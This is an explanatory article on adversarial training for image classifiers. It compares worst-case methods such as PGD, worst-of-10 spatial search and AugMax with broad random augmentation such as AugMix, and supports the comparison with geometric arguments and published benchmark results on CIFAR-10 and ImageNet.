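# Training classifiers on their weakest inputs: concentrated adversarial effort compared with broad augmentation

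## What does it mean to train on a classifier's weakest inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on slightly different ones. A developer can try to reduce these failures by changing the training data in two ways. Broad augmentation adds varied versions of the data, such as shifted or cropped photographs, without checking which of them the classifier gets wrong. The other method is to search for the inputs the classifier handles worst and train on those. Most research on this second method concerns images and is known as adversarial training.

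### Scores, loss and margin

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a cat gets the scores 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The classifier correctly predicts "cat". The standard softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here that gives about 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for truck.

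Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numerical settings, to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the classifier did. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. For this photograph, it is 0.35.

The margin measures something else: the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With $f_k(x)$ as the score of class $k$ and $y$ as the correct class,

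$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

The cat photograph has a margin of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. A positive margin means a correct prediction and a negative one means an error.

Now suppose someone alters a few pixels and the scores become 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0. The probability of "cat" drops to 41%, the loss rises to 0.90, the margin falls to −0.3, and the prediction is "dog". A negative margin always means the classifier has made an error, but a probability of 41% or a loss of 0.90 does not. If the other 59% were split evenly between dog and truck, the loss would still be 0.90 but the prediction would be "cat".

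### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a classifier mislabels it, such as a photograph that still plainly shows a cat but is classified as something else. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define this formally. If the classifier correctly assigns an input $x$ to class $c$, an adversarial example is a valid input $z$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and that the classifier assigns to a class other than $c$.

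The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the changes it permits depend on how distance is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice for images, $\epsilon$ caps the change to each pixel value, so an attacker may change every pixel a little. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the overall length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change on a few pixels.

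The formal definition assumes, rather than requires, that the altered picture still shows a cat. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the general assumption that small changes under the chosen distance do not alter the true class. With a large enough budget, this assumption is false. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier could get that right, so an error on it is not evidence about robustness.

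The budget is one part of a threat model, which states in full what an attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide threat models into goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker's goal may be any error or a particular one, such as making a filter classify a malicious program as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They justify the white-box case, which gives the attacker unrealistically generous access, as a test against the worst possible adversary.

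### How an attack finds a bad input

An image has thousands of pixel values, and nobody can try every combination that the budget allows. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It reverses the logic of training: the parameters stay fixed, and the input moves so that the loss goes up. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
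2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project the result back: any pixel that has left the allowed range returns to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

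where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\Pi$ is the projection. Take a pixel with the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105, then to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size, with seven steps, to train on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

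*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes less computation than PGD. It treats the loss as linear around the input and takes one step of the full size $\epsilon$. PGD doesn't rely on that simplification, but it is still a local search, so it can stop at an input whose loss is high but not the highest within the allowed range.

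### From average loss to average worst loss

Ordinary training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can produce:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

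In *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), Huang, Xu and colleagues trained networks on an objective of this form, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard way to state the problem. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of examples, PGD alters the inputs against the current network. One ordinary training step then updates the network on the altered inputs with their original labels, and PGD attacks the updated network with the next batch.

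This objective is appealing because if the inner maximum is small enough for an example, no permitted change to that example can cause an error. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack has tried, within its budget, to make it misclassify each input. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 300 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 60%.

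The 60% robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. A stronger attack might break another 150 images and lower the figure to 45%, with no change in the classifier. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack overstates it. Some defences cause gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead the attack to damaging inputs that still exist.

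Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make such figures comparable. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a margin-based loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack is now a common yardstick. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses as its testbed, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, and an attack designed for a particular defence may still do better.

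### Four places to concentrate

Adversarial training already concentrates effort in one respect, since it uses only the most damaging change to a photograph that PGD can find within the budget.

Across photographs it does not concentrate at all, because the objective is a plain average. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020) objects to exactly this. Suppose three photographs have worst-case losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4. The classifier gets the first two right even under attack and the third wrong, yet cutting any of the three losses by 0.1 improves the objective by the same amount. (Equal weight is not quite equal influence. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the correct class nears one, so badly classified inputs tend to pull harder on the parameters anyway.)

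A developer can also concentrate on vulnerable examples, mainly in two ways. Selective adversarial training attacks only a chosen part of each batch and leaves the rest unaltered. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) presents this as a way to save computation, since PGD uses as much on a photograph that was never likely to be misclassified as on a borderline one. Reweighting attacks every example but multiplies each loss by a weight $\omega_i$. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the weights have a fixed total, so giving one example more weight leaves less for the others.

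Training can also focus on a whole class or region of inputs, such as all cats or all photographs taken at night. The motive is that adversarial training leaves some classes much less robust than others, which is the starting point of both *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023). Giving extra weight to a class differs from giving it to vulnerable examples because it also increases the weight of examples in the class that were already safe.

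The remaining option is to concentrate on types of attack, such as small pixel changes, rotations, or stickers placed on an object. A developer can attack each training input in several ways and train mostly on whichever type succeeds. Mądry and colleagues describe training against several adversaries as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximum, so it fits the same framework as PGD but searches more widely.

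All four options need some measure of weakness, and the measures do not always agree. Take the original cat photograph, with scores 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and a second one with scores 2.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The first is weaker by margin (1.0 against 1.1), but the second is weaker by loss because its loss is higher (0.51 against 0.35). Counting the PGD steps needed to cause an error can also mislead. Wang and colleagues show an image that counts as robust because ordinary PGD never causes an error on it, although a slightly modified PGD does.

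Margin and loss also both describe the classifier at a single point, so neither measures how steeply its scores change nearby. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that however large a margin and however small a loss one requires, some classifier meets both requirements at some input while its scores change arbitrarily steeply around that input. This existence proof does not establish how often trained networks behave this way. Scores can also change sharply near an input without changing the prediction, so steepness is not itself an error.

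### What makes the search controlled

Broad augmentation here means any variation of the training data chosen without reference to the model's errors. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists many such techniques as generic data enhancement. Cutout blanks a random patch of an image, and MixUp overlays two images and blends their labels in proportion. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish ordinary augmentation, which imitates changes the developer expects in use, from adversarial examples, which are unlikely to occur naturally and expose flaws in the model.

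The two approaches can draw on the same changes to an input but differ in how they choose among them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) considers small rotations and shifts of an image. Broad augmentation applies one at random. The concentrated version, a "worst-of-10" search, tries ten at random and trains on the one with the highest loss under the current model.

Controlled exploitation is the second procedure with the added conditions that the labels stay correct and the changes stay within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to asking for labels on new points, except that each new point copies its neighbour's label instead of getting one from a human. Copying is safe only when the neighbour is close, which is why the changes need a budget. Distance is not always the right limit, though. Carlini and colleagues point out that for malware,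 what matters is that the altered program still does its damage.

Training should still include ordinary data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean loss and the adversarial loss equal weight, and Ye and colleagues add a clean loss over the whole batch, partly to keep the network from overfitting to the few examples under attack. Mądry and colleagues, however, train only on perturbed copies of ordinary images.

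The search also has to continue as the model changes. The network may now correctly classify an input that fooled it earlier, and it may have developed new weaknesses, so a fixed set of adversarial examples becomes less useful.

Tests of whether the training worked have to include held-out attacks, meaning attacks not used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to the attack it trained against, and that testing with that attack is likely to overstate robustness, even when it is the strongest one available. A held-out attack gives a better indication of whether training removed a weakness or only taught the network to withstand one way of finding it.

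## Why does random variation miss the inputs an attack finds?

An image classifier takes thousands of numbers as input. An attack can change each number slightly so that all the changes push the classifier's score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

### One direction among thousands

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, whose margin is

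$$M(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ lists the $d$ pixel values, $w$ lists a weight for each and $b$ is a constant. If $w$ has length 1, the margin equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes.

A change $\delta$ of length $r$ shifts the margin by $w \cdot \delta$. The worst change points opposite to $w$ and lowers the margin by the full $r$. A random change shifts it by $r u$, where $u$ is the component of a random unit vector along $w$. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ components add to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of $u$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a random change typically shifts the margin by $r/\sqrt{d}$ and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

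A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d$ = 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the image lies 0.3 from the boundary, and the budget allows a change of length 0.5. The worst change reduces the margin from 0.3 to −0.2 and flips the label. A random change of the same length typically shifts the margin by 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009.

To flip the label, a random change needs $u$ to be −0.6 or lower. A standard bound for random directions is

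$$P(u \le -t) \le e^{-d t^2/2}.$$

With $t$ = 0.6 the exponent is about −553, which puts the probability below about $10^{-240}$.

Drawing many random changes and keeping the most damaging one helps little. The most damaging of ten typically lowers the margin by about 0.014, and the most damaging of a million by about 0.044. But the gradient of the margin is $w$, so a single gradient computation gives the worst direction exactly.

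Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about training. On average, zero-mean noise leaves a linear score unchanged, and it often makes the input easier to classify. They describe adversarial training as searching the noisy inputs for the hard ones.

Whether random variation finds these inputs depends on the number of dimensions. A small rotation and shift of an image has only three, an angle and two offsets, so ten random tries can cover the space fairly well. A worst-of-10 search is therefore a sensible attack using rotations and shifts, but it is hopeless for changes to individual pixels because there are far too many dimensions to cover.

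### The same gap under a per-pixel limit

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ = 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst change moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The margin falls by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1.$$

If all 3,072 weights have the same size, each is 1/55.4 and their sizes add up to 55.4. The margin then falls by about 1.74, nearly six times the distance to the boundary in the example.

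If a coin toss for each value decides whether it moves up or down by $\epsilon$, the change is the same length as the worst one but typically shifts the margin by only 0.031. The chance of flipping the label is below $10^{-19}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities.

Equal weights are the extreme case. If all the weight sat on one pixel value, the worst change would lower the margin by only 0.031, and choosing the direction at random would find it half the time. The gap between the worst change and a random one comes from many small influences adding up. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the average size of the weights stays the same, the worst shift grows in proportion to the number of input values, while the cap on the change to each value stays fixed.

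Experiments that vary image resolution are consistent with this explanation. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell about fifteenfold on one image collection as resolution rose from 64 to 400.

### Do real networks behave this way?

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) distinguished robustness to noise from robustness to attack for linear classifiers. Neural networks are nonlinear, so their decision boundaries can curve. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly.

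They also studied a case between the two, which they call semi-random noise. Chance picks $m$ directions, and an attacker then searches all combinations of those directions for the smallest change that flips the label. Up to constant factors, the length of that change is

$$\sqrt{d/m} \times \text{the distance to the boundary}.$$

With $m = d$ this is an ordinary attack, and with $m = 1$ it is a single random direction. For the example image, a perturbation along a single random direction needs a length of about 0.3 × 55.4 = 16.6. An attacker with 31 random directions, about 1% of the total, needs a length of only about 3, so searching even a small, arbitrary part of the space recovers much of the advantage.

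The proof requires a very flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that touches the boundary while staying on one side of it. The ball's radius must be at least $5d/m$ times the image's distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, that is more than 15,000 times the distance. Real networks might well fail this condition, so they checked the formula on four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. For values of $m$ from $d/4$ down to $d/100$, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. These measurements support the formula for small subspaces, but not for anything close to a single random direction.

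Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested fully random changes. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a gradient attack succeeded on a median of about 90% of test images across the class pairs. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image and counted the image if any change caused an error.

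| Maximum length of the random changes, relative to the attack's | Vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images flipped | Vulnerable ImageNet images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | not measured |
| 5 times | 2.57% | not measured |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 2.5% (ResNet50), 1.4% (VGG19) |

ResNet50 and VGG19, two standard pre-trained networks, take inputs with about 150,000 dimensions. Random changes do much worse on them, as expected from the geometry.

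The linear calculation fits the 40.57% poorly, however. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, 2,000 random changes ten times as long would flip roughly three images in 100,000. Either the boundaries bend towards the images at that range or the attack often missed the shortest route, so the calculation exaggerates the gap for these networks. The practical conclusion still holds, because random changes twice as long as the attack's missed more than 99% of the vulnerable images.

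### What errors under noise reveal about nearby errors

Noise much larger than the attacker's budget does cause errors, and those errors can tell us about errors closer to the original input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the linear geometry to connect the two kinds of error in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but it shifts the margin of a linear classifier by only about $\sigma$. If the classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

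$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma$ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues tested this formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most test points fell close to the linear prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as we should expect given the networks' errors in noise, and a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them. The prediction can still be far off for a single image. For one panda photograph, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 based on errors towards one class. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack allowed to cause any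 error found one at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a second result, which holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If the error rate in noise is $\mu$ (below one half), the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. In the example above, at least half the noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error. This bound does not cover the clean image, for which the formula remains an approximation.

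Some theorists have used similar inequalities to prove that, for certain idealised data, any imperfect classifier must have adversarial examples, which would limit what any training method could achieve. But *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured the effect on concrete datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, which leaves room for more robust ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* adds that real images violate the assumptions of these proofs, because each class occupies a small part of the input space.

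Because the two kinds of error are linked, noise training and adversarial training also have overlapping effects. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, both increased the average distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. Random variation is therefore of some use against attacks, but only indirectly.

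### Why training on the worst input can work

Each step of adversarial training changes the parameters to lower the worst-case loss, but the worst input may move as soon as they change. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, deals with this problem. Write the worst-case loss for one image as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

If a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, and the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, then

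$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst input, so the developer can find that input, hold it fixed and take a normal training step. The worst input moves as the model changes, but for a small enough step this doesn't affect the step's direction.

Neural networks do not quite meet the conditions. Many contain ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. They also argued that when several inputs tie for the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them, if nonzero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this second claim with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

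When two inputs tie for the highest loss, training on only one of them can make the worst case worse. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both zero, and two altered inputs with losses $1 + 2a + b$ and $1 - a + b$, so both losses are 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first input alone sets $a$ to −0.2 and $b$ to −0.1. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1. A smaller step also raises the second loss, but by less. Lowering only $b$ by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

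Latorre and colleagues' remedy is to combine the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster than PGD training early on. But they report that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values. They also say that current theory cannot explain why. So the counterexample removes a guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary adversarial training usually fails.

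More commonly, the attack finds only a local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one parameter, $\theta$, and one input, $x'$, which ranges from −1 to 1. The loss is $\max(\theta x', 0)^2$. At $\theta$ = 1, the worst input is $x'$ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 2. But a gradient-based search can stop at $x'$ = 0, where the loss is flat. The loss and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ are both zero there, so training stalls although the worst-case loss is still 1.

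If PGD finds only a local maximum, the theorem supports a weaker claim, even when the gradient is not zero. Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the input PGD found is the worst. The training step then lowers the worst-case loss within that region, but the loss may stay high, or even rise, elsewhere in the budget.

How much this matters depends on how far PGD typically falls short of the worst input. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that one run usually does about as well as another, though they acknowledge that it cannot rule out a rare, much worse input that gradient searches seldom reach. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes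 that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but that training seems to work well in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

### Limits of the geometric argument

The argument assumes an opponent who optimises within a set of changes that the developer knows. Without such an opponent, the classifier in the linear example needs no fix, because the chance that random pixel noise of length 0.5 causes an error is below $10^{-240}$. Fawzi and colleagues call this robustness to noise a blessing of dimensionality.

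Natural variation, such as fog or a change in lighting, differs from both random pixel noise and the worst change within a pixel budget. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of such corruptions. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered it on fog from 90.4% to 72.7% and on reduced contrast from 92.2% to 77.0%. Training with mild Gaussian noise also raised the average, to 81.2%, but reduced accuracy on fog and contrast even further, to 71.5% and 58.9%. Both methods helped with some other corruptions that were not used in training, raising accuracy on one type of blur from 51.1% to about 80%. Whether training on small pixel changes helps against natural variation therefore depends on the kind of variation.

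Adversarial training against one perturbation budget can even make a classifier less robust to random noise. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits had learned to threshold pixel values, which blocks small changes to each pixel. Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network.

The calculation also doesn't establish which images deserve the most effort. It compares directions of change around a single image, and the ratio of $\sqrt{d}$ between the worst and the typical shift is the same for every image. Images differ in their distance to the boundary, and a very small distance weakens the case for a search. If the example image lay 0.005 from the boundary instead of 0.3, a random change of length 0.5 would flip its label about 29% of the time. Sutton and colleagues prove a general version of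 this result: when typical distances to the boundary shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, the chance that random noise causes an error no longer vanishes. A search is most valuable for images that are close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed, but not so close that random changes often flip their labels.

The right amount of protection may also differ between images. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that using one fixed perturbation budget for all inputs can conflict with accuracy, because the classes are farther apart in some regions than in others. They prove that for some data, setting the budget slightly too high makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. They propose giving each training example its own budget, for instance half the distance to the nearest example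 with a different label. Setting these budgets requires information about where the classes lie, which the comparison of random and worst directions does not include.

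## How do broad, worst-case and mixed augmentation compare?

Small image rotations and shifts allow a fairly clean comparison of broad and worst-case augmentation, because both can use the same changes and there are only three dimensions to search.

### Random rotations and the worst of ten

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their broad method trained on one random transformation of each image, and their concentrated method used the worst-of-10 search. They tested each network on random transformations and on a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift. In the grid test, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all 775 combinations.

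| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Random transformation | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation produced most of the gain in worst-case accuracy, and worst-of-10 training added another 10 points. On ImageNet, random augmentation added only 1.5 points and worst-of-10 training added 20 more. Part of that 20-point gap reflects accuracy on unaltered images, which fell by ten points with random augmentation but did not fall with worst-of-10 training. The rest reflects a smaller drop from unaltered images to the worst case (23 points after worst-of-10 training, against 33 after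 random augmentation). Worst-of-10 training even gave better results on random transformations, the test that should suit random augmentation best.

Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long, because the network has to process ten versions of each image before it can learn from one. The methods were therefore not compared at equal computation. Engstrom and colleagues also tried broader random augmentation, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and larger shifts, but this raised worst-case accuracy only to 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.9% on ImageNet.

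Worst-of-10 training can still miss rare failures. If a fifth of the allowed transformations cause an error on an image, ten random draws include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 10%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few damaging transformations, while a significant fraction failed on 20% or more of the grid. Missed failures probably explain some of the 23-point gap between random and worst-case accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10 after worst-of-10 training.

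A gradient search would not have closed the gap. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation, 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the angle and shifts left accuracy at 85.9%. Ten random draws cut it to 79.9%, and the grid cut it to 58.9%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient steps get stuck on them. So concentrating on damaging inputs doesn't always require gradients, and with so few dimensions, sampling can find more damaging inputs than gradient steps do.

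Random variation can also help at test time. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly transformed copies of each test image and took the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

A follow-up study, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), added a regularisation term that penalises the network for treating transformed versions of an image differently. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos, this cut worst-case error by about 20% (for example, from 30% to 24%) compared with earlier augmentation methods, including adversarial training, without extra computation. How training uses the damaging transformations therefore matters, as well as how it finds them.

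### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on nine of ten variations of a photograph and 3.0 on the tenth. Random augmentation minimizes the mean loss, 0.39, and trains on the tenth variation about one time in ten. Worst-case training minimizes the maximum loss, 3.0, and trains only on the tenth variation. A compromise is to minimize the average of the two highest losses, 1.55.

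An update to the network can improve one of these objectives while worsening another. For example, it might cut the highest loss from 3.0 to 2.0 but raise each of the other nine from 0.1 to 0.3. The mean of the worst two would then fall from 1.55 to 1.15, while the overall mean would rise from 0.39 to 0.47. The update is worth accepting if the developer expects an attacker, but not if they care about typical performance.

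Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, describe a continuous scale between the two extremes. For losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q$ = 1 this is the mean. As $q$ grows, large losses count for more, and the result approaches the maximum. The ten losses above give 0.95 at $q$ = 2 and 2.38 at $q$ = 10. Rice and colleagues mainly use this scale to measure robustness. At high $q$ a few rare losses dominate the sum, so simple random sampling estimates it badly. They developed a sampling method that targets those losses. They compared standard, augmented and adversarially trained networks and found that the best one depended on $q$.

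Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed a different compromise in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, which requires the network to handle most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. A parameter sets the share it may fail on. If that share is 10%, the example photograph has a loss of 0.1, because the single bad variation no longer counts. This objective is hard to optimise directly, so their algorithm minimises an average over the worst part of the losses, much like the mean of the worst two. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes tests of this approach on CIFAR-10, SVHN and handwritten digits.

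Ignoring a small share of failures is reasonable when variations occur by chance and an occasional error does little harm. It makes little sense against an attacker, who would look for exactly the variation that the objective leaves out.

### Random operations with adversarial mixing

Another compromise is to leave some choices to chance and search over the rest. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is the broad method from which this one starts. It makes each training image as follows:

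1. Build several chains of simple operations, three by default. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations to the original image.
2. Blend the outputs of the chains, using random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image, again in a random proportion.

AugMix also adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network if its predictions differ between the original and the augmented images.

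Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept the random operations but replaced the random blending with a search. With $w$ for the weights of the chains, $m$ for the balance between the blend and the original, and $g$ for the resulting image, AugMax looks for

$$m^*, w^* = \arg\max_{m,\,w} L(\theta, g(x; m, w), y),$$

where $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are non-negative and add to 1. It then trains the network on the result, $x^* = g(x; m^*, w^*)$, and on the original:

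$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta, x_i^*, y_i) + L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\big) + \lambda L_c(x_i, x_i^*)\right].$$

Here $L_c$ is the consistency loss and $\lambda$ sets its importance. With three chains, the search takes little compute because it has only three free numbers, $m$ and two of the weights, since the third weight follows from the other two. On ImageNet, one pass through the training data with this search took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, whereas PGD training took about ten times as long.

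To motivate the design, Wang, Xiao and colleagues plotted the internal features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 300 images from each of three classes. PGD examples were hard but clustered in a small region near the borders between classes. AugMix examples covered a wider area but were easy, with very few near a border. AugMax examples were spread out and hard. The plot illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because PGD attacked the same network and would naturally push its features towards a border.

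Benchmarks whose names end in "-C" provide better evidence. They apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to ordinary test images.

| Benchmark | AugMix | AugMax with new normalisation layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.08% | 92.11% | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 65.37% | 68.86% | 3.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 36.85% | 38.67% | 1.82 |
| ImageNet-C, both with DeepAugment | 45.84% | 46.55% | 0.71 |

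The two CIFAR figures are the largest gains among three networks, and the smallest were 0.87 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.79 on CIFAR-100-C. The ImageNet-C figure includes DeepAugment, which alters images by passing them through other networks with randomly disturbed parameters. Without DeepAugment, the gain was 0.43 points. AugMax slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images with or without DeepAugment.

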